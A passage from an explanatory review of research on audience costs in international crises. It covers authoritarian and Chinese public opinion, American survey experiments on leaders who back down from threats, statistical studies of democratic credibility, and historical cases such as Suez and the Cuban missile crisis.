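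The test is indirect because it measures whether a target fought back, not whether anyone at home was ready to punish the leader. Some of the disputes began with force and may have involved no threat. A target might also resist a personalist dictator because it expects him to keep his army at home to protect himself. Weeks thought this unlikely to explain her result, since such rulers are also less exposed to public anger over casualties. Her findings undermine the idea that only elections make threats believable, but they are weaker evidence that fear of the elite makes threats believable in autocracies.

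### Protesters and public opinion in China

Ordinary people can also put pressure on an autocrat. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) argues that a government can signal its resolve by allowing nationalist protests against another country. Protests threaten stability and are hard to repress, so a government that means to compromise has good reason to stop them early. If it lets them grow, foreign governments can see that conceding has become dangerous for it.

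This argument holds only if the public dislikes retreat. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis and the other reminded people of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government didn't act on. A government can therefore gain approval by sounding tough without committing itself to act, as long as its threats are vague.

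Chinese leaders may also be able to soften the public's reaction to a retreat. In 2015, Quek and Johnston presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan (*Can China Back Down?*, 2017). Their results suggest that public pressure might ease if leaders threatened economic sanctions instead of force, accepted United Nations mediation, appealed to China's peaceful identity or stressed the economic cost of war. American military threats risked making the public more hostile. An adversary who threatens a government to make it retreat may therefore make retreating politically harder.

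Experiments of this kind test only whether people disapprove. Li and Chen (2021) ran a further series in China, reported in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, and treat public disapproval as a necessary foundation for theories of authoritarian audience costs. Disapproval isn't sufficient, because Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out. It constrains a leader only if he fears that it could cause unrest or that party rivals could exploit it.

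Foreign experts pay attention to Chinese public opinion. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* (Chubb 2024) surveyed 799 international affairs specialists about a hypothetical crisis. While the two governments handled the crisis privately, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. Once Chinese public opinion entered the scenario, American, British and Australian experts were more likely to raise their estimates of China's resolve than experts from six countries in the region. But Chinese publicity pushed experts towards approving a military response and standing firm more often than towards compromise, so a rival may believe that China is resolved and still refuse to give way.

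### Six conditions for an audience cost

Combining Weeks's three requirements with Schelling's point that an audience must learn both the demand and the outcome, and Fearon's point that a leader must fear the penalty, gives a list that none of these scholars set out in this form.

1. The audience sees both the commitment and the retreat. A vague threat can obscure the commitment and a secret concession can hide the retreat. The estimates in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* point to a free press as one influence on the size of audience costs.
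2. The audience wants to punish the retreat, and to punish it more than it would have punished the same concession without a threat.
3. The audience has the means to do so, such as votes, dismissal or the withdrawal of support that the leader needs.
4. Its members can coordinate. A single powerful backer meets this condition automatically.
5. The leader minds the punishment. Someone about to retire may not care about losing office, though he may still care about his reputation.
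6. The adversary knows that the other five conditions hold.

The first five conditions are enough for lock-in if the audience's punishment would make retreat worse for the leader than war. This is true whatever the adversary believes, because the leader is the one comparing the two outcomes. The sixth is necessary for the commitment to improve his bargaining position, since an adversary won't concede because of a penalty it doesn't know about.

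An audience that the challenger doesn't know about therefore raises the risk of war without deterring attack. In the earlier example of a defender and a challenger, a public threat committed every defender to fight, but war occurred only 30% of the time because challengers knew about the penalty for backing down. Suppose the penalty is just as real, but challengers don't know about it and think the threat is empty. Three quarters of them attack, as they would if the defender had stayed silent. Every defender now fights, so war occurs 75% of the time, twice as often as with no threat.

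Leaders of new regimes may come closest to this position. Their voters or colleagues may be able to remove them, but foreign governments have no past removals to judge by. In Weeks's data, the targets of new regimes resisted more often than the targets of stable democracies.

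## Do citizens punish leaders who back down?

Real crises provide poor evidence of whether citizens punish empty threats, because leaders choose which threats to make. A president who expects backing down to anger the public will either avoid the threat or carry it out, so the retreats historians can observe are mostly ones the leader expected to survive politically.

Political scientists avoid this problem by running survey experiments. They write several versions of an imaginary crisis, give each version to a randomly chosen group of people, and ask everyone whether they approve of how the leader handled it. Because the groups are random, differences in approval between large groups must come mostly from differences in the story.

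### The basic experiment

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) reported the first direct experimental evidence of audience costs. American respondents read that one country had invaded another. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to send troops but didn't send them. Approval was 16 percentage points lower in the second version, and because the United States stayed out in both, the difference came from the threat.

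Tomz also varied the invader's form of government, motives and military strength, and the American interests at stake, and found a penalty for backing down across a wide range of conditions. The penalty appeared throughout the population, especially among politically active citizens, who have the most influence over policy. When people who disapproved gave their reasons, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another. Excluding those who also thought him incompetent for misreading the situation, the figure was 61%.

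The penalty for backing down grew with escalation only once fighting had begun. A president who added a show of force to his verbal threat lost no more by retreating than one who had only spoken. This fits poorly with Fearon's model, in which leaders increase the penalty step by step before any fighting starts.

### Vague and specific threats

In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) found that leaders could control the penalty for backing down, without fighting, by how they worded the threat. In an experiment in late 2006, 10,400 Americans each read one account of a foreign government that massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border and later invaded. The United States did not use force in any of the accounts.

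Approval of the president's handling of the crisis was 40% when he had said that the United States would stay out, 25% when he had said that it "will not tolerate" the invasion, and 16% when he had said that the American military would protect the smaller country. The audience cost was 15 points for the vague threat and 24 for the specific one. Disapproval rose from 25% with no threat to 46% after the vague one and 61% after the specific one.

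Trager and Vavreck illustrate the difference with two real statements. The first President Bush declared that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand", which left open what he would do. President Kennedy said on television during the Cuban missile crisis that the United States would turn back any ship found carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. Trager and Vavreck expected that Kennedy would have lost more than Bush by failing to act, because anyone could have seen that he had broken his word.

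Leaders therefore have some control over how firmly they commit themselves. The result also helps explain why governments prefer vague warnings, as Snyder and Borghard found, although the hypothetical president still lost considerable public approval by backing down after saying "will not tolerate."

### Is a lost war worse than a broken threat?

To test whether a public threat could produce lock-in, Trager and Vavreck surveyed 2,500 registered voters in October 2008. They added scenarios in which the president went to war and others in which the other side gave way. Every threat was now specific, and both hypothetical wars lasted a year and killed more than 4,000 American troops.

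| What the president did | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Said the country would stay out, and stayed out | 35% |
| Threatened force, then backed down | 24% |
| Threatened force, fought and failed | 40% |
| Threatened force, fought and succeeded | 55% |

Approval was highest when the other side withdrew after the threat, though not clearly higher than after a successful war. Once a president had made the threat, backing down was by far the worst choice for approval, worse even than fighting a war he was certain to lose.

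Trager and Vavreck concluded that leaders can make audience costs large enough to commit themselves, as Fearon's models assume. But the threat doesn't fully explain the appeal of war in these figures. Approval was an estimated 5 points higher after a lost war than after staying out, although the sample was too small to establish that the difference was real. Respondents seem to have given the president credit for trying to help the victim of an invasion.

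Respondents may also have found it easy to accept a lost war described in a few lines of text. At the time of the survey, the United States was fighting two real wars, public support for them was falling, and George W. Bush's approval was at its lowest yet. Voters who live through a failed war hear about the deaths for years, so the 40% probably overstates what a real president would get.

The president's party mattered too. After an unsuccessful war, 53% disapproved of a Republican president and 34% of a Democratic one. Trager and Vavreck attribute this to the parties' reputations. Voters expect Republicans to be readier to use force, so they suspect a Republican who loses a war of having been too eager to start it. A Democrat who fights looks as though he had no choice. By the same reasoning, a Democrat who stays out of a conflict should look weak. Among voters loyal to neither party, 65%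 disapproved of a Democrat who stayed out, compared with 23% for a Republican.

The figures for independents come from only 47 people, divided between the two versions. In the sample as a whole, party had no clear effect when the president stayed out. A follow-up with 664 students, which gave a Democratic president a reputation as either a hawk or a dove, produced results much like those for the two parties. Americans in these studies disliked a president who broke his word whichever party he belonged to, so party did not change the basic audience cost. They disagreed mainly over how to judge a president who kept his word by going to war.

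### Breaking a promise to keep the peace

If people object to inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises peace and then goes to war. Abraham Lincoln said in his 1861 inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the southern states. By the end of June he was planning an attack on Confederate forces in Virginia.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tested the idea on 2,226 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The scenario was again a foreign country invading its neighbour. The president either promised to stay out or threatened to send troops, and then either sent them or didn't. Respondents weren't told how the intervention turned out, so they judged the decision rather than its result.

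| What the president had said | Approval if he stayed out | Approval if he sent troops |
|---|---|---|
| The United States would stay out | 51% | 41% |
| The United States would send troops | 29% | 53% |

The president lost 22 points for breaking a threat and 12 for breaking a promise to stay out. He did 10 points better by keeping the peace than by fighting if he had promised to stay out, but 24 points better by fighting if he had threatened force, a shift of 34 points. These results are some of the clearest experimental evidence for lock-in. They also show that public commitments can hold a leader back from war, which theories of audience costs rarely consider.

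Levy and colleagues had no theory that predicted a larger penalty for breaking a threat than for breaking a promise to stay out, but they offered two explanations afterwards. First, people may assume that a president who goes to war after promising not to has learned something new. Respondents were 8 points more likely to believe this of him than of a president who abandoned a threat. Second, people may take "we will stay out" to mean "we will stay out for now". A threat to send troops if an attack continues specifies when the president must act, so a failure to act is easier to recognise.

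The two kinds of broken promise hurt the president in different ways. Abandoning a threat raised the share of people who called him incompetent by more than 30 points, and it did about as much damage to their view of his country's reputation and of the credibility of its future promises. Going to war after promising peace raised that share by only 8 points and hardly affected the country's reputation, but it damaged the credibility of future promises as much as abandoning a threat did.

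Levy and colleagues took this to mean that people care about whether others will believe their country. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Americans also punish foreign leaders who bluff. The questions may partly explain the disagreement, because someone who has just read about a broken promise will naturally say that other countries will be slower to trust the next one, whether or not that is why they disapproved. Levy and colleagues call these results a first cut.

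### Two penalties in one number

The gap in approval between staying out and backing down may reflect more than dislike of inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that audiences punish leaders both for saying one thing and doing another (the inconsistency cost) and for threatening to use force in the first place (the belligerence cost). A president who stays out incurs neither cost, while one who threatens and retreats can incur both. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) raises a similar objection to earlier experiments and adds a third possible reason for disapproval, that the leader seems incompetent.

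How strongly a threat binds a leader depends on whether citizens punish her for making it or for breaking it. Suppose a prime minister loses 8 points of approval for making a threat, because people think it reckless, and another 12 for breaking it. An experiment that compares staying out with backing down would report an audience cost of 20 points. But once she has made the threat, she has lost the 8 points whatever she does next. Only the other 12 give her a reason to fight, because she can avoid losing them by keeping her word.

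The belligerence cost of a threat is thus a sunk cost, so it doesn't push the leader towards war, though it may persuade a rival that she is serious. If people also dislike the actual use of force, she has even less reason to fight. For example, if fighting lost her 5 points, she would gain only 7 by going to war instead of retreating, about a third of what the experiment appeared to show.

To separate the cost of threatening force from the cost of inconsistency, researchers need a group that reads about a leader who makes a threat and keeps it. In Levy and colleagues' study, approval of such a president was 53%, against 51% for a president who promised to stay out and did, so the average respondent did not penalise the threat or the use of force. Voters in Trager and Vavreck's study approved most of a president whose threat worked. In both studies, nearly all of the audience cost seems to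 have come from the inconsistency.

But an average can hide opposite reactions from different groups. Hawks tend to worry that inconsistency harms their country's reputation, while doves worry just as much that belligerence and intervention harm it. A leader who depends on hawks would then lose little support by making a threat but a lot by backing down. One who depends on doves would lose support as soon as she made the threat and might win some of it back by retreating. The same ultimatum could therefore make it harder for the first leader to back down than for the second.

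Whether citizens punish a leader for backing down also depends on the issue in dispute. Clark (2021), in *Trade Rage*, found that Americans disapprove of a president who threatens to raise tariffs but generally support him if he then backs down, apparently because they don't want to pay higher prices. Such a threat carries a belligerence cost but no inconsistency cost, so it doesn't commit the president to imposing the tariffs. Americans do punish presidents who abandon other economic threats, and in one comparison they were even less forgiving of abandoned threats of sanctions than of abandoned threats of military force. The reaction to tariff threats therefore probably reflects who would pay for the tariffs, rather than a general indifference to broken economic threats.

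### How leaders reduce the penalty

A leader who has to retreat can try to explain why. Levy and colleagues told some respondents that the president abandoned his threat after new information suggested that involvement was not in the national interest, and that military experts agreed. His approval was 65%, 14 points higher than that of a president who had promised to stay out all along and 12 points higher than that of one who carried out his threat.

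With that excuse, the president no longer had any reason to fight for the sake of his approval. The excuse helped less when he broke a promise of peace. It raised his approval from 41% to 51%, about the same as the 53% for a president who had threatened force and used it.

Other experiments suggest that the president's word alone is not enough to excuse backing down. In an earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), which Levy and colleagues followed closely, new information also removed the penalty, but the president who backed down scored only 6 points higher than one who had stayed out, a difference that could be due to chance. Trager and Vavreck tested a weaker explanation, in which the president said that using force was not in American interests at the time and that he would use diplomatic pressure to make the invader withdraw. This did not reduce the audience cost.

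The difference may lie in who vouches for the change of mind. Levy and colleagues told respondents as fact that the president had new intelligence and that experts agreed with him. In a follow-up, they tested the two separately, and each reduced the penalty, the new intelligence slightly more than the experts' agreement. A real president would have to persuade the public of both while his opponents disputed them.

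Easy excuses also weaken threats. If a rival government knows that a leader can cite new intelligence and back down without being punished at home, it has less reason to believe she will fight. An excuse helps her most if she finds it after the crisis has begun and nobody expected it.

The opposing party can make a retreat easier or harder to defend. In Trager and Vavreck's first experiment, Republican support in Congress raised approval of a Democratic president who had decided against using force by 9 points, while Democratic support for a Republican who did the same added 2. People learned more from an endorsement by the party they expected to favour force, so a leader who wants to avoid war gains most from the support of hawks.

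### What the other side believes

The subtitle of Tomz's *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (2009) lists attitudes, expectations and institutions. The experiments described so far are about attitudes, but a threat's bargaining power also depends on what foreigners expect.

In October 2025, for *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a dispute in 2035 over an American military base in Country B. Country B's rival, Country A, wants the base gone. In some versions Country A's leader threatens to remove it by force, and in others he makes no threat. The United States says that it will keep the base, and Country A does nothing. Takei and colleagues also varied whether a dictator or an elected government led Country A.

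They then asked whether the people of Country A would approve of how their leader had handled the situation. The share who thought so was 28.6 percentage points lower when he had made an empty threat, so Americans expected a foreign public to react much as Americans did in the earlier experiments. Respondents may have just imagined how they would feel about their own president, but a rival who correctly predicts the public's reaction that way will still take the threat seriously.

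Before respondents knew how the crisis ended, they also judged how likely Country A was to attack if the United States kept the base. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points when Country A was a democracy and by 23.7 points when it was a dictatorship. The expected drop in approval was about the same, at 27.1 points for the democracy and 30.0 for the dictatorship. Takei and colleagues concluded that both kinds of leader can effectively tie their hands.

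That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Respondents said whether the dictator's people would disapprove, but not whether they could do anything about it. If Americans believed the threats because they expected the public to punish a retreat, they should have believed the democracy's threats more than the dictator's, unless they thought a dictator has other people to fear. They may have believed the threats for another reason, such as the damage a bluff would do to Country A's reputation abroad. Experiments in Russia and China have found that citizens there also disapprove of empty threats, but they don't show whether foreign governments consider that disapproval when they judge a threat.

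Comparing public threats with private ones tests audience costs more directly, because a domestic audience can punish a leader only for a threat it has heard. When Americans judged hypothetical crises that varied in several features at once, both kinds of threat made them think a country was more likely to stand firm. Public threats had a slightly larger effect. If that difference measures the domestic audience's contribution, most of a threat's effect on these judgments comes from something else.

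Costly signals don't always convince the people they are meant for. Takei and colleagues cite an experiment by Quek (2016) on sunk costs, in which people with high resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, but paying did not change how credible others found their threats. A broken promise may be easier to understand than a sunk cost, since everyone has been embarrassed by one. But a few officials, not the public, decide whether to call a bluff. Takei and colleagues argue that ordinary people are a reasonable substitute for officials, and cite research on resolve in which members of Israel's parliament answered much as the American public did.

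### From disapproval to a political cost

Survey experiments make it unusually easy to notice that a leader has broken his word, because everyone reads the threat and the retreat a few moments apart. Trager and Vavreck, following Tomz, listed the facts of the crisis at the top of each page of questions so that nobody would forget them. Many real voters miss the threat, forget it, or hear about the retreat from a politician or broadcaster who wants them to see it a certain way. These experiments therefore measure how much people would mind a leader backing down if they noticed it.

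Nomikos argues that the benchmark in most of these experiments biases them towards finding audience costs. They usually compare a president who backs down from a threat with one who announces that he will stay out and then keeps his word, which is unusually reassuring. Many real leaders who concede without a threat say nothing, or say that they are considering their options, and Levy and colleagues note that citizens might respond differently to silence.

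Nomikos compared how Americans judged American and foreign leaders. The audience cost was smaller for foreign leaders, almost entirely because Americans thought less of foreign leaders who stayed out than of American leaders who did. The benchmark, approval of leaders who stay out, can therefore change the size of an audience cost even when people feel much the same about the retreat.

The estimates also vary a good deal. Trager and Vavreck found an audience cost of 24 points for a specific threat in 2006 and 11 in 2008, when they described the crisis slightly differently, and they warn against comparing the two directly. Together with Tomz's 16 points and the 22 that Levy and colleagues found, these results leave little doubt that Americans disapprove of empty threats in these scenarios, but they don't support a single number that could be applied to a real crisis.

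All of these respondents were American, and some samples were far from representative. In Levy and colleagues' sample, 86% were under 44, compared with 44% of American adults. The main results held within groups such as men, women and graduates, although some were less certain in smaller groups.

Citizens may also punish an unnamed president more readily than one whom half the country supports. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment, run between the 2016 election and the inauguration, that varied whether the leader was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "the President". Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump. This is good evidence that citizens punish leaders who back down even when party feeling is strong, though Trump had not yet made or broken a threat as president, or defended doing so to his supporters.

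A voter can dislike how a president handled an invasion and still think he is doing a good job overall, or vote for him because of the economy. In 2021, Croco and colleagues asked separately about approval of the leader's handling of the situation and approval of the leader in general, as did Takei and colleagues. The figures from Tomz, from Trager and Vavreck, and from Levy and colleagues all concern the handling of the crisis, so they probably overstate the damage to a leader's chances of staying in power.

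Data on leaders' time in office also give reason for caution. Trager and Vavreck cite research by Chiozza and Goemans (2004), who found that democratic leaders could not expect to stay in office longer after winning a war than after losing one, or longer after obtaining a concession than after fighting or staying out. Leaders may avoid the wars and threats that would ruin them, in which case the penalty would not show up in these data. Another possibility is that international crises rarely decide elections. Survey experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't observe real votes.

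## Have leaders been trapped into war by their own threats?

Researchers have found very few leaders who clearly went to war because they had threatened to. They disagree about why. Audience costs may be too small to drive a leader to war, or leaders may avoid them so carefully that the historical record shows little evidence of them.

### Why the penalty is hard to observe

Kenneth Schultz explained in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) why audience costs are hard to measure. Leaders avoid bluffs that could hurt them badly, so the failed bluffs on record understate the penalty for backing down.

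Suppose ten leaders each face a dispute in which they would give way if the other side stood firm. Five of them would lose 25 points of approval if a bluff failed, and five would lose only 3. If leaders bluff only when the possible loss is below 10 points, the five who would lose 25 will not bluff. A historian who studied every failed bluff would find an average loss of 3 points, although the average potential loss for all ten leaders is 14.

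The penalty for backing down is also hard to observe when leaders do make threats. A leader who would suffer badly by backing down usually makes a threat only when she is ready to fight, and a rival who knows this will often give way. In either case she does not back down. Some researchers have therefore called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science, as Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*.

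The most obvious test of the theory is to check what happens to leaders who back down. Snyder and Borghard cite a 2000 test by Gelpi and Grieco that found no sign that audience costs add to the punishment of democratic leaders. A defender can reply that those leaders backed down because they knew they would face little punishment. Snyder and Borghard think this reply goes too far. A threat ties a leader's hands only if backing down carries a real risk of punishment, and some leaders who take that risk will misjudge it or be unlucky. Leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can find out what consequences they faced.

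### Do democracies' threats work better?

Another approach is to study whether threats succeed rather than what happens after a retreat. If democratic leaders face heavier audience costs, as Fearon assumed, their threats should succeed more often than dictators' threats.

Early studies found that democracies had an advantage in international crises. Partell and Palmer (1999), in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, compared data on military disputes with data on political institutions and national strength, and reported strong support for Fearon's model. They also found that relative strength affected who prevailed, which fits the model less well, since in that model visible strength has no direct effect once a crisis has begun. Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) and Gelpi and Griesdorf's *Winners or Losers?* (2001) also found a democratic advantage.

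Such an advantage could have sources other than audience costs. Democracies may analyse policy better and pick easier targets, or their open debates may make it easier for a rival to see what they want. Schultz himself stressed the opposition party, which has reason to attack a threat that voters dislike. When it supports the threat instead, a foreign government learns that the country is united behind a policy it has the means to carry out. The rival then gives way because the threat has broad support, without needing to consider what would happen to the leader if she broke her word.

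In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) questioned whether democracies have an advantage in making credible threats. They found that the two datasets researchers had used most often, Militarized Interstate Dispute and International Crisis Behavior, contain few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind.

The problem starts with the Militarized Interstate Dispute data, which count as a dispute any incident in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. If a patrol boat seizes a foreign trawler for illegal fishing, the incident can enter the data even though no one made a threat. The trawler's government will usually only protest, so a researcher who counts a threat as successful when the target doesn't respond with force will record a successful threat.

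Suppose, for example, that 60 of a democracy's 100 disputes are seizures of this kind, compared with 20 of a dictatorship's 100, and that 95% of seizures meet no military response. The remaining disputes involve real threats, which succeed 40% of the time for both countries. The democracy will appear to get its way in 73% of its disputes and the dictatorship in 51%, although their threats work equally well.

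Records of who won a dispute can also mislead, because a country can win a war after its threat has failed. In 1991 Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait, and an American-led coalition drove his army out. The United States won, but its threat had failed, because the purpose of a threat is to get one's way without fighting. A study that counts such victories as successful threats makes democracies' threats look more effective than they were.

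Downes and Sechser then repeated the test on a dataset of explicit demands that states had backed with threats of force. Democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states. This result removes much of the statistical support for the idea that democracies' threats are more believable. It also weakens Weeks's comparison of dictatorships, which relied on the same kind of dispute record as the original test.

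Audience costs may still exist despite this result, because a country with more credible threats may ask for more, and its rivals may then refuse it as often as they refuse a less credible country that asks for less. The dataset also covers only demands that a rival change something, and leaves out warnings against a future act, which are easier to obey because the target only has to do nothing.

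An average across all democracies may also mix governments that face an audience cost with governments that face almost none. Potter and Baum analysed military disputes over 35 years and found that voters learn of foreign policy blunders only where the news media reach them effectively and the opposition is strong. Where either is missing, a leader can abandon a threat with little fear of the voters.

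### Estimating the cost from behaviour

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to measure audience costs without assuming which countries have them. They modelled two countries that, every month and indefinitely, choose at the same time whether to act peacefully, make a threat or show of force, or attack. The more hostile of the two actions decides whether the next month begins in peace, crisis or war. A country incurs its audience cost when it de-escalates from a crisis or war while its opponent keeps going.

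They fitted this model to 179 pairs of countries over the 180 months from 1993 to 2007, about 95% of which were peaceful. The data record how often each country started disputes and how often it backed out of them. A country that rarely backs out when its opponent stands firm would probably lose a lot by retreating. They estimated the audience costs that made the recorded behaviour most likely, after allowing for trade, military strength, wealth and levels of democracy. All 125 countries for which they produced an estimate appeared to lose something by backing down.

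The model then let them ask how behaviour would change if one country's cost went up. They counted each pair twice, once from each side.

| Effect of raising one country's audience cost | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| That country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| That country starts more disputes | 81% |
| Its opponent starts fewer disputes | 84% |
| The pair spends more time at peace | 65% |

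Most earlier studies had found that leaders with high audience costs start fewer disputes, because they have more to lose. In these estimates, the same costs make a leader more willing to start a dispute. She knows she will stand firm once it begins, and that her opponent knows this too, so she expects to gain more from starting it.

Higher audience costs everywhere would still mean more peace, because each country's cost discourages its opponent more than it encourages the country itself. Suppose countries A and B each start a dispute in 5% of months, and raising one country's audience cost adds 1 point to its own rate and takes 2 points off its opponent's. If only A's cost rises, A becomes more aggressive and starts disputes in 6% of months, but B's rate drops to 3%, so the combined rate falls from 10% to 9%. If both costs rise, each country starts disputes in 4% of months and the combined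 rate falls to 8%. When Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco raised both countries' costs together in their model, peace increased in 80% of pairs.

North and South Korea follow this pattern. Raising both countries' audience costs by about two units, on a scale where elected presidents without foreign rivals average 17, made peace about 8 percentage points more likely. Israel and Lebanon don't follow it. Raising Lebanon's audience cost made both sides less likely to start a dispute, but the disputes that occurred lasted three to four months longer, and the two countries spent less time at peace overall. Of all the estimates, this one comes closest to lock-in, because the governments found disputes harder to leave.

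The correlation between a country's democracy score and its estimated audience cost is only 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. Having foreign rivals matters more and reduces the cost. South Korea, Israel and India have moderate costs for democracies, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters who live under threat give their leaders more freedom to avoid a war. If so, audience costs are weaker where war is most likely.

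The model measures something broader than an audience cost in the strict sense. It assigns a cost to any country that backs down before its opponent does, whether or not its leader made a threat. The estimate can therefore include anger at the concession itself, and a leader who made no threats but has a hawkish public may appear to have a high audience cost. The percentages are also the model's predictions, not observations of countries whose costs actually rose. The data come from the same family of dispute records that Downes and Sechser criticised, so a month in which a navy seized a trawler may count as a month of crisis.

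### Looking for a trapped leader

Archives can show what leaders thought they were risking. Snyder and Borghard wrote that conclusive evidence would be a public that opposed military action before the threat and then punished its leader for not carrying the threat out. They reviewed crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state and found no clear case of this.

Snyder and Borghard gave four reasons, which they tested on crises that they thought should favour the theory. The first is that leaders avoid threats that would commit them. The second is that citizens care more about the policy than about whether the leader has been consistent. The third is that citizens who worry about national honour do so whether or not anyone has made a threat. The fourth is that authoritarian governments don't analyse a democracy's threats in terms of audience costs.

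The Suez crisis of 1956 contains the clearest broken ultimatum. In July the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British and French company had run. At the end of October Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt. They then gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull back from the canal, demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it, and threatened to intervene if either side refused. Nasser refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields and a small force landed, but the United States threatened to cut off financial help while the pound was in trouble. Britain and France stopped fighting on 6 November and then withdrew.

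The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, lost little support. In September, 49% of Britons had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34% had favoured it. Early in November, 44% thought the military action wrong and 37% thought it right. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with the way Eden had handled the situation, and in December 53% thought he had been right to accept the ceasefire. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health. His party won a larger majority in 1959. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, stayed in office and grew more popular. Critics attacked Eden for making the threat and for deceiving Parliament about Israel, but the opposition did not complain that he had stopped the military action too soon.

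One could object that Eden carried out part of his threat and that American pressure gave him an excuse for stopping. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the landing had fulfilled the ultimatum. That doesn't fully answer the point about the excuse, since experiments suggest that voters forgive a retreat when they accept that circumstances have changed. Still, Suez shows that a leader can survive breaking an ultimatum that the public never wanted.

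During the Iran hostage crisis, voters punished President Carter, but for reasons other than backing down from a threat. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. In December, 76% of Americans approved of Carter's handling of the crisis, but by January 58% wanted stronger action. On 17 April 1980 Carter said that if new sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was some sort of military action. A week later he sent a rescue mission, which he had to call off, and he never attacked Iran.

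By June 1980, 74% rated Carter's handling of the hostage crisis negatively. He lost the election that November, though only 8% of voters said that the hostages had been the main influence on their choice. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that he had failed to match his words with deeds, but pollsters never asked about this, so the polls can't rule it out. The polls do show that the public became hawkish first and pushed Carter into threatening force. In early April, before his clearest threat, 77% already said that he should have given Iran an ultimatum in the first 72 hours.

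### Nehru and Kennedy

The Sino-Indian War of 1962 is the closest example of a leader trapping himself into war. India and China disputed a remote stretch of their mountain border. In September 1959 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his government's uncompromising letters to China, and the public, which had known nothing of the dispute, was furious. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would no longer be prime minister if he gave up the territory. Both sides sent troops forward, and in October 1962 China attacked and defeated the Indian army. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow concluded that Nehru had become trapped by the nationalism he had stirred up.

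Snyder and Borghard disagree, arguing that Nehru wanted a hard line throughout and was too secure to fear losing office. Public interest in the border had faded by the end of 1960, when he ordered the troops forward. He and the public also believed that India would win, so neither saw a reason to give way. The historian Neville Maxwell wrote that publicity had kept Nehru from changing his policy, but that Nehru had chosen the policy himself.

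If publicity did constrain Nehru, it did so by persuading Indians that China was an aggressor, so they would have resented a concession whether or not he had made any threat. Schelling's union officers use the same method. It can trap a leader as firmly as an audience cost can, and it can outlast the leader, because a successor who never made the threat would face the same public.

The Cuban missile crisis provides the most direct evidence of a leader regretting his words. On 4 September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. His adviser McGeorge Bundy later said the warning was meant to calm hawks at home, and that nobody seriously expected the Soviets to do it. By 16 October the United States had photographs of the missiles. Kennedy told his advisers, half joking, that he should have said in September that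 he didn't care. Because he had said he would not accept the missiles, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks.

A week later, after he had announced a blockade, Kennedy and his brother Robert agreed that Congress would have impeached him if he had not acted. It isn't clear how much of that fear came from the September warning. About 70% of Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba before they knew of the missiles, and the Treasury secretary warned that leaving them in place could give the Republicans the House of Representatives. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara thought the warning left Kennedy some choice, because he had promised only that the United States would act, and surveillance and a blockade could count as acting. Kennedy also traded away American missiles in Turkey in secret, so that no audience could punish him for the concession.

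Kennedy was willing to make the threat because he expected never to have to carry it out. The selection argument does not rule out that mistake. Even so, he did not go to war over it. Snyder and Borghard also looked at threats that democracies did carry out, including those against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, the Taliban in 2001 and Serbia in 1999. They judged that in no case had American leaders used a threat to commit themselves to a war they would otherwise have avoided.

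### Did the other side notice?

A commitment deters only a rival who understands it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often talked about American politics, but he seems to have drawn the wrong conclusions. He expected Kennedy to keep quiet about the missiles until after the November elections. When his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, predicted a political explosion in the United States, Khrushchev said he would not change his policy. During the Suez crisis, Nasser watched British opinion and found Eden's threat less believable as a result. Films of a huge anti-war rally in London persuaded him to cancel his plans to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla.

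Katagiri and Min (2019) examined the question on a larger scale in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*. They digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 and used statistical methods to compare Soviet statements and actions with the White House's judgments of Soviet resolve. Actions affected those judgments more than words did, and private statements affected them more than public ones. Public statements were also noisier, meaning that serious messages were harder to pick out.

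The result fits poorly with audience cost theory, which predicts that officials give more weight to a rival's public statements than to private ones. But a single crisis can't settle the matter, particularly when the speaker was a Soviet leader whose domestic audience was hard for Americans to see.

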